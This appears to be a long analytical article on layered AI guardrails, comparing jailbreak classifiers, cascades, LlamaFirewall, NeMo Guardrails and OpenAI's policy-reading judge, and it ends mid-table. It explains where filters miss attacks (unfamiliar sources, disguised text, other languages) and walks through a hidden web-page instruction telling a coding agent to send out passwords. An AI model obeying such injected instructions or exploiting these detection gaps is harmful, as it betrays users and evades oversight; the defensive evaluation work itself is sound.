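Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, says the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, and that the classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes a similar margin as temporary while Anthropic works on false positives. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.1. Its cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those on its predecessor, Opus 5.

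Anthropic's next release, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, keeps the division between a public and a restricted form. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with falls of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the lower number of blocks can't confirm this, since it would also fall if the classifiers missed more attacks.

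## GuardChain: when a cheap first filter is confidently wrong

An activation probe is useful only to an operator who runs the chatbot and can read its internal states. A company that rents a chatbot through an API needs a first stage that works from the text alone. Fixed patterns and word counts, both decades old, are the cheapest to run and need only an ordinary processor, not a graphics card. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* measures how well they detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot produce what it would otherwise refuse. The researchers, from the Indian university BITS Pilani and the London company Trustwise, built these methods into a cascade called GuardChain. It did well on attacks from familiar sources. On attacks from new sources, the word-counting classifier was usually wrong with high confidence, so GuardChain let most of them through without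 passing them to its stronger model.

### Three stages and a margin

The first stage blocks any prompt that matches one of a set of pattern rules. Each rule describes a sequence of characters, such as a phrase telling the chatbot to disregard its instructions. The check takes less than a millisecond. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), a comparison of guards for contract review, uses as its baseline a filter that flags a passage if it matches any of five patterns. Such rules are fast and precise on known wording, as *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) explains, but they miss paraphrases.

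The second stage is a word-frequency classifier that runs on an ordinary processor. The researchers tried several, including a support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted scores for the words in a prompt, and LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees.

The third stage is Mamba-130M, a neural language model with 130 million parameters. It is tiny by current standards but still needs a graphics processor to run quickly, taking 24 milliseconds per prompt with one and about 1.7 seconds without.

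GuardChain uses the middle-band rule to decide which prompts to escalate. Its margin, δ, is how far a score can be from 0.5 and still count as uncertain. The researchers set δ to 0.15, so the second stage blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35 and sends the rest to Mamba.

### How a classifier counts words

A word-frequency classifier converts each prompt into a long list of numbers, with one position for every word or two-word phrase in a fixed vocabulary. The usual weighting is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its basic form, the weight of a word is

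(times it appears in the prompt) × log(N / n),

where N is the number of training prompts and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose there are 10,000 training prompts, of which 9,000 contain "the" and 50 contain "unrestricted". With natural logarithms, one "the" has a weight of about 0.1 and one "unrestricted" about 5.3, or fifty times as much. During training, the classifier learns which positions on the list tend to go with attacks.

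GuardChain's word list has about 15,000 positions. Another version counts fragments of three to five characters, which helps with misspellings because a misspelled word still shares some fragments with the correct one. The researchers also added eight simple measurements, including the prompt's length and its share of punctuation.

The vocabulary is fixed when training ends, so a word that never appeared in training adds nothing to the score. For example, if the training attacks were mostly long role-play scripts, the vocabulary may not include "drug". When someone then asks in one plain sentence how to drug a stranger's drink, the classifier scores only words like "how" and "drink", which are common in harmless prompts. The score may be 0.05, although a careful reader with so little information would say 0.5. The score depends only on the known words and doesn't show that the important word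 was missing.

### Familiar sources, new sources and disguised text

The researchers collected prompts from nine public datasets and ran three tests. In the first, they mixed all nine sources and split the prompts at random into training and test sets, so the test attacks resembled the training attacks. In the second, they trained on four sources and tested on the other five. In the third, they altered the characters in the prompts to disguise the wording.

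| Classifier | F1, familiar sources | F1, held-out sources | Held-out attacks caught | F1, disguised text | Delay | Price per million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on words | 0.964 | 0.424 | 27.0% | 0.910 | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 26.0% | 0.948 | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | 97.5% | 0.927 | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |
| DeBERTa-v3 (transformer) | 0.963 | 0.645 | 47.9% | 0.684 | 27.5 ms | $7.68 |
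| Gemma-2-2B (transformer) | 0.974 | 0.795 | 66.5% | 0.687 | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |

On familiar sources, the word counters nearly matched DeBERTa and Gemma, two transformers fine-tuned on jailbreak data. Most current guard models are built on transformers, a type of neural network. DeBERTa cost 45 times as much per request as the SVM, and Gemma cost 80 times as much.

The researchers calculated the prices behind those ratios by multiplying the delay for a single prompt by the hourly price of a rented machine, without running anything on the rented machines. That formula gives a price of $0.19 for the SVM, which lowers the ratios to about 41 and 72. It also assumes that a graphics processor handles one prompt at a time. Prices from Waibl and colleagues show that processing prompts in batches is far cheaper, so a busy operator would probably save less than the table suggests.

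On held-out sources, every word-frequency classifier had an F1 below 0.43. F1 is a poor guide here because 3,196 of the 3,296 test prompts are attacks, so a program that flagged everything would score 0.985. PromptGuard-86M, a small classifier from Meta, scored 0.984 despite flagging all 100 harmless prompts, and Mamba scored 0.981 despite wrongly flagging 42 of them. The share of attacks caught is more informative, and the SVM and LightGBM each caught about a quarter.

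Part of the drop may reflect a change of task. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) classes two of the five held-out sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, as collections of harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. A classifier that has learned to recognise the elaborate framing of a jailbreak may miss a blunt request, which has none. Real users send both, so the failure still matters.

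On disguised text the ranking reversed, and LightGBM beat Gemma by 26 points of F1, but the two may not have trained on comparable data. In an appendix, LightGBM scores 0.35 on disguised text, compared with 0.948 in the main results, and 0.991 on the held-out sources, compared with 0.412. The most likely explanation is that the appendix used a classifier trained on all nine undisguised sources, while the LightGBM in the main results had trained on disguised examples before its disguised test, as Mamba certainly had. The reversal may therefore mostly reflect the benefit of training on disguised text rather than the strength of word counting.

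The same appendix weakens the case for Mamba. The researchers used a single trained version of it for all three tests, and its training data probably included the held-out sources. A word counter can reach 0.991 after training on those sources, so Mamba's 0.981 is weak evidence for the researchers' explanation that it grasps what an attack is trying to do. The transformers' results look like a fairer guide to what a neural model gains on new sources. The transformers caught about half and two thirds of the attacks, compared with a quarter for the word counters.

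### What the third stage recovered

The complete pipeline used pattern rules, LightGBM and Mamba. On familiar sources, the patterns settled 18% of prompts and cut the average delay from 49 to 32 milliseconds, but they also lowered F1 from 0.968 to 0.909. LightGBM never receives a prompt that a pattern has blocked, so it can't correct a mistaken match. The size of the drop suggests that the patterns blocked several hundred of the 2,756 harmless prompts. On held-out sources, they caught one of 3,196 attacks.

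LightGBM caught another 888, which left 2,307, or 72% of all the attacks. The researchers say that LightGBM confidently judged all of these harmless and that none reached Mamba, a failure they call confident miscalibration. Their detailed counts imply that the number was somewhat lower. Mamba caught 397 of the 2,307 when it was connected, so those must have scored inside the margin. The other 1,910, about 60% of all the attacks, got through the whole pipeline. Mamba on its own missed only about 80 attacks, so at least 1,830 of the 1,910 must have gone through on LightGBM's verdict alone.

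Escalating 20% of the held-out prompts raised the share of attacks caught from 28% to 40%, and F1 from 0.435 to 0.573. Wrongly flagged prompts rose from 3 to 7 out of 100, still far fewer than Mamba's 42. If Mamba had already been trained on these sources, the true gain may be even smaller.

The pipeline has trouble justifying itself on familiar sources too. It escalated 1.9% of prompts, scored 0.911 and took 33 milliseconds, while Mamba alone scored 0.960 in 24. What the cascade saves is money. For held-out traffic, the cascade formula gives

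$2.77 + 0.203 × $6.80 ≈ $4.15

per million prompts, against $6.80 for Mamba alone. The paper's own figure is $3.58, which appears to leave out LightGBM's cost on the prompts it escalates.

### Why moving the threshold does not repair it

An operator might respond to these misses by widening the margin, δ. On held-out sources, increasing δ from 0.05 to 0.15 raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573, because some attacks had scored just outside the narrower margin. The paper recommends this as a simple and effective fix, but also says that confident miscalibration requires a design change, not just threshold tuning.

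The second statement fits the evidence better. Many harmless messages score 0.05, so any band wide enough to include an attack with that score includes them too. In the appendix on disguised text, with the SVM as the second stage, widening δ from 0.05 to 0.35 raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.82 but increased the escalation rate from 6% to 55%. At a δ of 0.5, the classifier would escalate everything and serve no purpose. Temperature scaling doesn't help either, because it keeps the messages in the same order.

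A single margin also fails for a classifier whose best threshold is far from 0.5. On a set of toxic comments, LightGBM's best threshold was 0.15, and GuardChain's usual margin escalated 99.5% of the comments.

Operators can't rely on the escalation rate as a warning, either. GuardChain's rose from 1.9% to 20% on held-out sources, a change they would probably notice. But Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, found the opposite in a cascade that classifies images. As they gradually degraded the images, accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%, while the escalation rate fell from about 50% to between 34% and 39%. The small model became less accurate but escalated fewer images, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone tracking only computing costs.

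### Training a router to recognise hard cases

A confidence margin escalates messages the small model is unsure about. It would be better to escalate messages that the small model gets wrong and the larger model gets right. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier, called a router, to find these messages.

The researchers ran two static guards, the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3, on the same labelled examples. An example counted as hard if the small guard was wrong and the large one was right. All others counted as easy, including those that both guards got wrong, because escalating them would not help. Hard examples were scarce, so the researchers had a language model write seven paraphrases of each training example. The router is a small neural network that takes as input the small guard's internal state just before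 the verdict. Like an activation probe, it adds little computation.

On one test set, the small guard had an F1 of 0.67 and the large one 0.71. An ideal router would reach 0.81 while using the large guard for only 5.09% of cases. It would beat the large guard alone because it would keep the small guard's verdict wherever the large one would introduce a mistake.

The real router was much less accurate. Lee and colleagues measured its F1 score for finding hard cases, which averaged 0.50 over six test sets. Escalating whenever the small guard was uncertain (a score between about 0.11 and 0.89) averaged 0.35. The router did better on five of the sets but worse on OpenAI's moderation data, where it scored 0.35 against 0.42. In most tests, the router still brought the combined system close to the large guard's accuracy with less delay.

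Calibrating the small guard with temperature scaling before applying the uncertainty rule made the results worse, lowering the average from 0.35 to 0.17. Calibration moves more scores to the middle, so the rule escalates more messages, many of which the small guard had already classified correctly. Even a perfectly calibrated score indicates only how likely the small guard is to be wrong, not whether the large guard would do better.

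In principle, a router can catch a small guard's confident errors, because its training labels depend on whether the guard was right, not on how sure it was. But it has to learn from examples of such errors, and Lee and colleagues warn that it depends heavily on how representative its training data is. Word counting makes this harder because it discards words outside the vocabulary before any router can use them. GuardChain's researchers tried a router that used the classifier's score and five simple features of the text. On familiar sources, it slightly improved F1 while escalating only 1.1% of prompts. The router had learned to rely on the classifier in conditions where the classifier was reliable, so on disguised text it escalated just 0.4% of prompts and scored 0.31, below the 0.39 of a fixed margin.

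Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft tested error prediction on unfamiliar data more directly. They gave GPT-5.4 a prompt, a guard's verdict and ten worked examples from other datasets, and asked it whether the verdict was correct. For the weakest of three guards, GPT-5.4 was right 84% of the time, compared with 58% for trusting every verdict. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the best version of the method gained 11 points on average but helped on only 6 of 13 datasets. Because a verdict is either "harmful" or "harmless", predicting that it is wrong amounts to reversing it. The method is therefore close to having a large model judge every message, which a cascade is meant to avoid.

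### Checking a sample of what passed

Another remedy is to send a random share of the messages the filter passes to the judge, whatever their scores. This stops very few attacks, but it lets the operator see that attacks are getting through.

If the first stage confidently passed 600 of the 1,000 harmful messages in the earlier example of a million messages, a 1% sample of the passed traffic would contain about 10,000 messages, about six of them harmful. If it missed only 50, as in the original example, the sample would usually contain one harmful message or none. A judge that wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless messages would add about 30 false flags, so with 600 misses a person would have about 35 messages to check. Judging the sample would cost about $5 at the GPT-5.2 price given earlier. The confirmed attacks can then go into the classifier's next training set, which is probably the most useful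 result.

Faulkner and colleagues point out that contracts and data-handling promises can prevent people from reading live messages, and that some settings also prohibit models from reading them. They tested a version that gives the error predictor only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each message. This version changed accuracy by −0.5 to +3.1 points, too little to replace reading the messages.

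As a more targeted approach, the GuardChain paper suggests escalating prompts when an unusually large share of their words is missing from the classifier's vocabulary. This takes almost no extra computation and should help with disguised text, but it would help less against an attack written entirely in common words.

### A first stage that captures meaning

The remaining option is to replace word counts with a classifier that treats "drug" and "sedate" as similar even if only one of them appeared in the attacks it was trained on. Activation probes and small multilingual encoders both do this, which reduces the problem of new sources but doesn't remove it.

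In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained simple probes on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. When tested on prompts from the same datasets it was trained on, the probe ranked an attack above a harmless prompt 99.6% of the time. This fell to 91.2% when Fomin held out each dataset in turn. With the usual threshold, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench, and wrongly flagged 17% of ordinary business emails.

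A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, using the model's internal features. Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so recognising the dataset is often enough to give the right answer in an ordinary test. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as rebalancing the training data and removing the features that identified a dataset. The best improved average accuracy on held-out data by 0.7 percentage points, and the worst reduced it by 1.75.

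Even so, a probe that catches 43% of an unfamiliar collection is more useful than a word counter that catches a quarter, although the two were trained on different data. Operators who adopt either one still need to test it on whole sources held out of training, because both would have looked nearly perfect on a random split.

### What this implies for a language missing from training

The GuardChain experiments used only English, so this is an inference from how the classifier works. If its training data contains no Yoruba, nearly every position in the word list will be zero for a Yoruba message, apart from names and borrowed English words. The score will then depend mainly on the classifier's default and on measurements such as length and punctuation. A request for help poisoning someone and a question about a child's medicine could receive almost the same score.

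If that score is below 0.35, as it was for most of the unfamiliar English attacks, GuardChain passes nearly everything in Yoruba, including attacks. If it is between 0.35 and 0.65, every Yoruba speaker waits for the third stage. If it is above 0.65, GuardChain blocks all their messages. Counting character fragments might make the results less uniform, but many of the matches with English would be accidental.

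The operator can find out by scoring a few hundred harmful and harmless Yoruba messages and checking whether the two groups' scores differ. If they don't, no threshold will separate the groups, and it is safer to detect the language first and send those messages straight to a judge that can read it. If 5% of a million messages are in such languages, this adds 50,000 judge calls, or about $25 at GPT-5.2's price. That would more than triple the bill, since the English cascade in the earlier example cost about $10 in total.

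## LlamaFirewall and NeMo Guardrails: toolkits that run separate detectors together

All three stages of GuardChain check the user's prompt for jailbreaks. A guardrail can also combine detectors that look for different problems in different places. This is especially useful for agents, which are language models that can browse the web, send messages or write code for a user. An agent can do harm even when its user asks for nothing harmful, because a web page or email it reads may contain hidden instructions. Security researchers call this attack a prompt injection.

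Meta built LlamaFirewall, an open-source toolkit against such attacks, and uses it in its own products. Its three main modules are a fast classifier, an LLM judge and a set of rules for checking code (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, *LlamaFirewall*, 2025).

### What each module inspects

The fast classifier, PromptGuard 2, scans users' messages and the text that an agent's tools return, such as web pages. It looks only for explicit attempts to override the agent's instructions. Its predecessor also tried to detect subtler manipulation, but it had no information about the user's goal and raised too many false alarms. Meta narrowed the task, added training data and changed the loss to improve precision on unfamiliar text. On a private English test, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21.2% to 97.5%.

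PromptGuard 2 comes in two sizes. The 86-million-parameter version takes 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics processor. The 22-million-parameter version takes 19 milliseconds and catches 88.7% of the same attacks. Meta's model documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, gives 512 tokens as the limit for a single check, so operators have to split longer texts. A page of 10,000 tokens becomes 20 pieces. If each harmless piece has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the page has about an 18% chance of triggering at least one.

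The LLM judge, AlignmentCheck, runs after each of the agent's actions. It receives the user's goal, the agent's earlier steps, the latest action and any reasoning the agent wrote down, then judges whether the action serves the goal. It is instructed to let doubtful actions pass. Meta withholds the text returned by tools because hidden instructions in it could manipulate the judge as well as the agent. The judge therefore can't see why an unexpected step was necessary. If a page legitimately directs the agent to another website, the visit may look like a hijacking.

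CodeShield inspects the code that an agent writes. It uses static analysis, which means examining code without running it, and its rules cover more than 50 known types of security weakness. A quick scan takes about 60 milliseconds and settles 90% of cases. The other 10% go to a fuller analysis that takes about 300. By the cascade formula, the average delay is roughly

60 + 0.1 × 300 = 90 milliseconds.

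Meta tested CodeShield on hand-labelled samples of AI-written code, 50 per programming language. It caught 79% of the insecure samples, and 96% of its flags were correct. The 96% figure would be lower where insecure code is rarer.

### One task through all three modules

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to let an application filter its users by email domain. The agent opens a web page that contains sample code and a hidden instruction to send the project's passwords to a stranger. PromptGuard scans the page. If it detects the instruction, LlamaFirewall drops the page before the agent can use it.

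If the instruction avoids familiar wording, PromptGuard may miss it, and the agent may start to open the password file. AlignmentCheck compares this action with the user's request, which has nothing to do with passwords. If AlignmentCheck flags the mismatch, LlamaFirewall stops the agent before it sends anything.

Now suppose the page contains no hidden text, but its sample code inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database command, which would let a visitor add commands of their own. PromptGuard has nothing to detect, and AlignmentCheck should pass the action because writing this code serves the request. Only CodeShield is designed to catch the problem. It rejects the code, and the agent revises it until the code passes.

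### What the second module adds, and what it costs

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested PromptGuard and AlignmentCheck, but not CodeShield, on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 agent tasks. They used recordings of ten language models doing each task with and without an injected instruction. They counted a successful attack as stopped if either module flagged it at any point, and a completed harmless task as lost if either module flagged it.

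| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck (Llama 4 Maverick) | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Adding AlignmentCheck to PromptGuard stopped about three quarters of the remaining attacks but reduced completed tasks by 4.3 percentage points. Adding PromptGuard to AlignmentCheck stopped about 40% of the remaining attacks and reduced completed tasks by only 0.4 points. An operator who already runs the AlignmentCheck judge therefore has little reason to leave out the PromptGuard classifier.

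Whether to add the judge, AlignmentCheck, depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an operator handles a million tasks and attackers target 1,000 of them. At the benchmark's rates, AlignmentCheck would stop about 58 attacks that PromptGuard missed, and it would interrupt about 43,000 harmless tasks that the agent would have completed. This tradeoff may be acceptable for an agent that can transfer money, particularly if the user can approve an interrupted action, but it would be hard to justify for one that only suggests restaurants. Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend full checks for high-security uses and are exploring a version that runs only in high-stakes situations.

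The judge is also slow. In one published example, two consecutive checks took 0.86 and 1.49 seconds, so a task with ten actions might take about 12 seconds longer. A smaller model would be faster but less accurate. On Meta's own set of 600 scenarios, Llama 4 Maverick detected over 83% of hijackings and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases. Models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters raised far more false alarms. On AgentDojo, models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters blocked attacks but also stopped many legitimate tasks.

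The benchmark may overstate the advantage of the judge, AlignmentCheck, because a more sensitive classifier provides nearly the same protection. Meta's documentation reports that the larger PromptGuard prevented 81.2% of AgentDojo attacks at a threshold that reduced completed tasks by 3%. If both tests used the same recordings, this would lower the attack success rate from 17.6% to about 3.3%. AlignmentCheck lowered it to 2.9% but reduced completed tasks by nearly 10%.

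A fairer test of the judge would use attacks without the standard phrases that PromptGuard detects. The AgentDojo recordings contain only one kind of attack, as Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge. The recordings also come from models more than two years old, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Replaying them can't show how an attacker would adapt or how an agent would continue after losing a page.

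### NeMo Guardrails: rules written as dialogue flows

LlamaFirewall comes with detectors for particular security risks. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is more like a programming kit for conversations. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, introduced it together with Colang, a language in which operators write rules as dialogue flows. The pharmacy from the first section could write this one:

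```
define flow overdose question
  user ask about overdose
  $safe = execute check_intent
  if $safe
    bot answer with poison line number
  else
    bot refuse and give helpline
```

The flow starts when a language model labels a message "ask about overdose". The operator guides this labelling with a few sample questions. The word "execute" runs a check, which can be a fast classifier, an LLM judge or an ordinary program. The last four lines set the kind of reply the user gets, and the model writes the words.

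In the original design, a reply takes three steps. The language model labels the message, NeMo finds the matching flow (or has the model propose a next step if no flow matches), and the model writes the reply. The steps must run in order because each uses the result of the one before it. Rebedea and colleagues estimated that this tripled both the delay and the cost of an ordinary reply.

The rule is exact, but it has no effect if the label is wrong. The best model in the 2023 tests correctly labelled 82% of 231 banking questions covering 77 topics. With only one sample question per topic and exact matching, the same model labelled 50% correctly. Current models presumably do better, but an operator still has to test whether a flow starts when it should.

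Rebedea and colleagues also tested general moderation with 100 harmful and 100 helpful requests. The older model text-davinci-003 refused 24 of the harmful ones by itself. When it also judged each incoming message, the system blocked 87 harmful and 3 helpful requests. When it judged the replies too, the system blocked 97 harmful and 5 helpful requests. The benefit was smaller for gpt-3.5-turbo, which already refused 93 harmful requests by itself. With both checks, the system blocked about 99 harmful requests and 2 helpful ones.

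### From half a second to fourteen

Operators can now attach small specialised models instead of relying on a general model for every check. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* tested this on 215 interactions with a company chatbot, using an LLM judge to score the results.

| Checks | Average delay | Policy violations detected |
|---|---|---|
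| Chatbot's own instructions only | 0.91 s | 75.0% |
| Content safety | 1.29 s | 83.0% |
| Content safety and jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 89.1% |
| Content safety, jailbreak detection and topic control | 1.44 s | 98.9% |

Topic control, the last check, added nearly ten percentage points and only 0.08 seconds. A separate detector was useful because blocking jailbreaks and harmful content doesn't stop a company chatbot from discussing subjects outside its job. The gain over the unguarded chatbot is a factor of about 1.3, while NVIDIA's product page advertises 1.5 with up to five checks. The table has no false positive rate, so it doesn't show how many legitimate questions the extra checks blocked.

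*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) measured a much longer delay in a system that processes security logs. A model asked directly whether each input was an attack caught 50 of 200 attacks. NeMo's default checks raised this to 189 and wrongly blocked one harmless log (0.1%). But the median delay rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because a message that passes needs three model calls in sequence. NeMo can reject an attack early, so harmless messages usually take longest.

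False positive rates vary just as much. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (Maiorano, 2026) compared several guardrails on 111 legitimate questions and 369 attempts to get a programming tutor to break its rules, mostly by giving complete solutions.

| Guardrail | Attacks missed | Legitimate questions blocked | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiorano's own filter | 46.3% | 0% | 2.5 ms |
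| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 38.5% | 3.6% | 74 ms |
| NeMo with GPT-4.1, balanced setting | 0% | 16.2% | 1.5 s |
| NeMo with GPT-4.1, permissive setting | 2.4% | 0% | about 1.7 s |

PromptGuard missed far more attacks here than in Meta's test, probably because a student can ask for a complete solution without trying to override any instructions. An LLM judge can apply a rule about homework, though NeMo cost $12.50 per thousand queries. Changing its setting from balanced to permissive allowed all 18 wrongly blocked questions and let through only nine attacks. Maiorano's queries are synthetic, and zero errors among 111 is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%. Even so, the results suggest that the choice of checks and the wording of their instructions matter more than the toolkit that runs them.

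### The case for separate modules

An operator can replace one module without changing the others. For example, the larger PromptGuard 2 is the same size and speed as its predecessor but catches over four times as many attacks at a 1% false positive rate. A replacement can still leave a gap. PromptGuard 2 no longer targets subtle hijackings, so an operator who relied on the old version to catch them also needs AlignmentCheck.

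Separate modules also make mistakes easier to trace. If PromptGuard flagged a page, the operator can examine that text and adjust the threshold. AlignmentCheck provides written reasons, but they can mislead. In one published example, a shopping agent followed an injected instruction to list saved apartments. A 1-billion-parameter judge correctly flagged the agent, but its explanation cited a failed product search instead of the injected instruction.

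The main drawback is that each module adds false positives, as expected when checks run in parallel. On AgentDojo, PromptGuard alone reduced task completion by 0.7 percentage points, AlignmentCheck alone by 4.6, and the two together by 5.1, so their false alarms hardly overlapped. Their misses overlapped more, since 1.8% of attacks succeeded against the pair, compared with about 1.2% if the misses had been independent.

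A module can add false positives without adding protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards in their stack separately against an automated attack. One of them, a guard model, reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but five of the other six made no detectable difference. Against another kind of attack, the guard model let through 19%. An operator can find a module that adds nothing by testing the guardrail with and without it, using more than one kind of attack.

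Modules can also disagree. In the AgentDojo test, a flag from either module counted as a block, so AlignmentCheck could not overturn a false alarm from PromptGuard. The weighted average that Anthropic uses would need a score from both modules, but AlignmentCheck returns only yes or no. LlamaFirewall and NeMo let operators program a response other than blocking, such as asking the user to confirm an action.

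NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends running checks at the same time if they are independent and spend most of their time waiting for an outside model. It warns of errors if a check changes the user's message. For example, one check might remove a patient's name while another is still processing the original. NVIDIA advises developers to run checks one at a time when debugging.

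In May 2026, the project page for NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* listed version 0.21.0 as the latest release. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* describes an optional faster engine that runs content-safety, topic and jailbreak checks together. This engine is an early release and lacks the standard engine's telemetry, the automatic record of what the software did. An operator who chooses it for speed may therefore find mistakes harder to trace.

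### Languages

Meta tested PromptGuard 2 in English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, using machine translations of its English test. On the multilingual data, the larger version ranked an attack above a harmless prompt 99.5% of the time, and the smaller version did so 94.2% of the time. In August 2026, Meta's developer page still recommended PromptGuard 2, and it recommended the smaller version for operators who handle only English.

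These ranking scores can hide poor recall. The original PromptGuard scored 98.7% in English but caught only 21.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The smaller new model's multilingual score is below 98.7%, so it may miss most non-English attacks at a false positive rate that operators could tolerate. Meta reports recall at a 1% false positive rate only for English, and it did not test Yoruba or Javanese.

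AlignmentCheck can work in any language that its underlying model handles well, but its instructions and worked examples are in English, and Chennabasappa and colleagues don't break down its results by language. CodeShield is the least affected by the developer's language, because its rules match programming code, and a database command has the same structure whether the developer speaks Yoruba or English. The paper puts the number of programming languages CodeShield covers at seven in one place and eight in another.

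NeMo's coverage depends on the models attached to it. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) tested NemoGuard-8B, an NVIDIA guard model, on multilingual prompts and reported F1 scores of 95.4% in English, 77.4% in Chinese, 34.9% in Indonesian and 21.1% in Arabic. The paper promotes a competing product, but PolyGuard, a third-party guard, scored 84.9% in Arabic and 74.6% in Indonesian in the same table. An operator with many Arabic-speaking users could therefore replace the content-safety model and keep the rest of the guardrail. NVIDIA's current tutorial uses a newer content-safety model, Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3, which the table does not include.

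Both toolkits let operators add pattern rules, but these need separate work for each language. Maiorano's filter relied heavily on 30 patterns, some of them in Portuguese, yet it missed 73.5% of Portuguese attacks and 25.1% of English ones. Accents and literal translations got around many of the patterns. A NeMo flow could also miss questions in other languages if the operator provides sample questions only in English. The language model may not recognise a Yoruba question about an overdose as the topic that starts the pharmacy's rule, and the intent check would then never run.

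## OpenAI: a judge that reads the policy, placed behind fast filters

LlamaFirewall and NeMo let operators choose their detectors, but enforcing a rule that no detector covers still requires a general model or a newly trained classifier. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two guard models that check content using a written policy given as input. Anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. OpenAI based them on Safety Reasoner, a tool in its own products, where small classifiers select the content that Safety Reasoner evaluates.

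### From written policy to label

Each call to gpt-oss-safeguard includes the operator's policy and the content to classify, which can be a message, a reply or a conversation. The model writes its reasoning about which rules apply, then returns a label in the format the policy specifies. The reasoning and label are returned separately, so software can act on the label and store the reasoning for a reviewer. The operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and higher settings take longer.

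The larger model has 117 billion parameters and the smaller one 21 billion. According to Microsoft, they use only 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion of these, respectively, to process each token. An operator therefore needs enough memory for the whole model but much less computation than its size suggests.

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by giving it policies and content to label, and rewarding it when its judgement matched that of human experts. Its training examples include the policy, unlike an ordinary classifier's, so it can learn how a written rule leads to a label and apply new rules the same way.

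OpenAI did not train gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning directly. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the operator's policy. A reviewer should therefore check any rule cited in the reasoning against the policy.

### Three words that change a label

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. A video-game forum that wants to remove posts about cheating might write this one:

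```
CHEATING POLICY

INSTRUCTIONS
Return 1 if the post violates this policy and 0 if it does not.

DEFINITIONS
Cheating: using outside software or a bug to gain an advantage.

VIOLATES (1)
Posts that explain how to cheat or where to get cheating software.

SAFE (0)
Posts that report cheating, complain about it or discuss tactics.

EXAMPLES
"This program shows you enemies through walls." -> 1
"Archers beat knights if you keep your distance." -> 0
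```

Suppose a user writes, "If you save while the shop is open in the solo campaign, your gold doubles." The post explains how to use a bug to gain an advantage, so its label should be 1. A moderator then adds "over other players" after "to gain an advantage" in the definition. Nobody else is playing in a solo campaign, so the label should change to 0. The forum doesn't have to relabel or retrain anything.

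The new wording could also change labels that the moderator wanted to keep. OpenAI suggests testing a draft policy on sample content before adopting it, to find overly broad definitions and unclear examples.

The guide's other advice would suit a manual for human moderators. A policy's examples should include both labels and be close to the boundary between them. For instance, one of OpenAI's sample policies allows users to ask where to buy a certain medicine, but not where to buy it for a dangerous online challenge. The policy should also avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", which cause confusion, and state which rule takes precedence if two conflict.

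Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can produce reasonable results with about 10,000 tokens. OpenAI evidently treats the range as a guideline, since its sample policy on dangerous challenges has about 800 words, roughly twice the recommended length. The sample is part of a set of ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, which OpenAI published in March 2026 with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). The set covers six subjects, including graphic violence, harmful body ideals and age-restricted goods, and operators can use it to start a policy library.

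### What 46% accuracy means

OpenAI compared six models on a private test and two public ones. The private test gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label for every policy was right. The public tests were a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, a collection of users' messages to an open-source chatbot.

| Model | All policies correct | F1, 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
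|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
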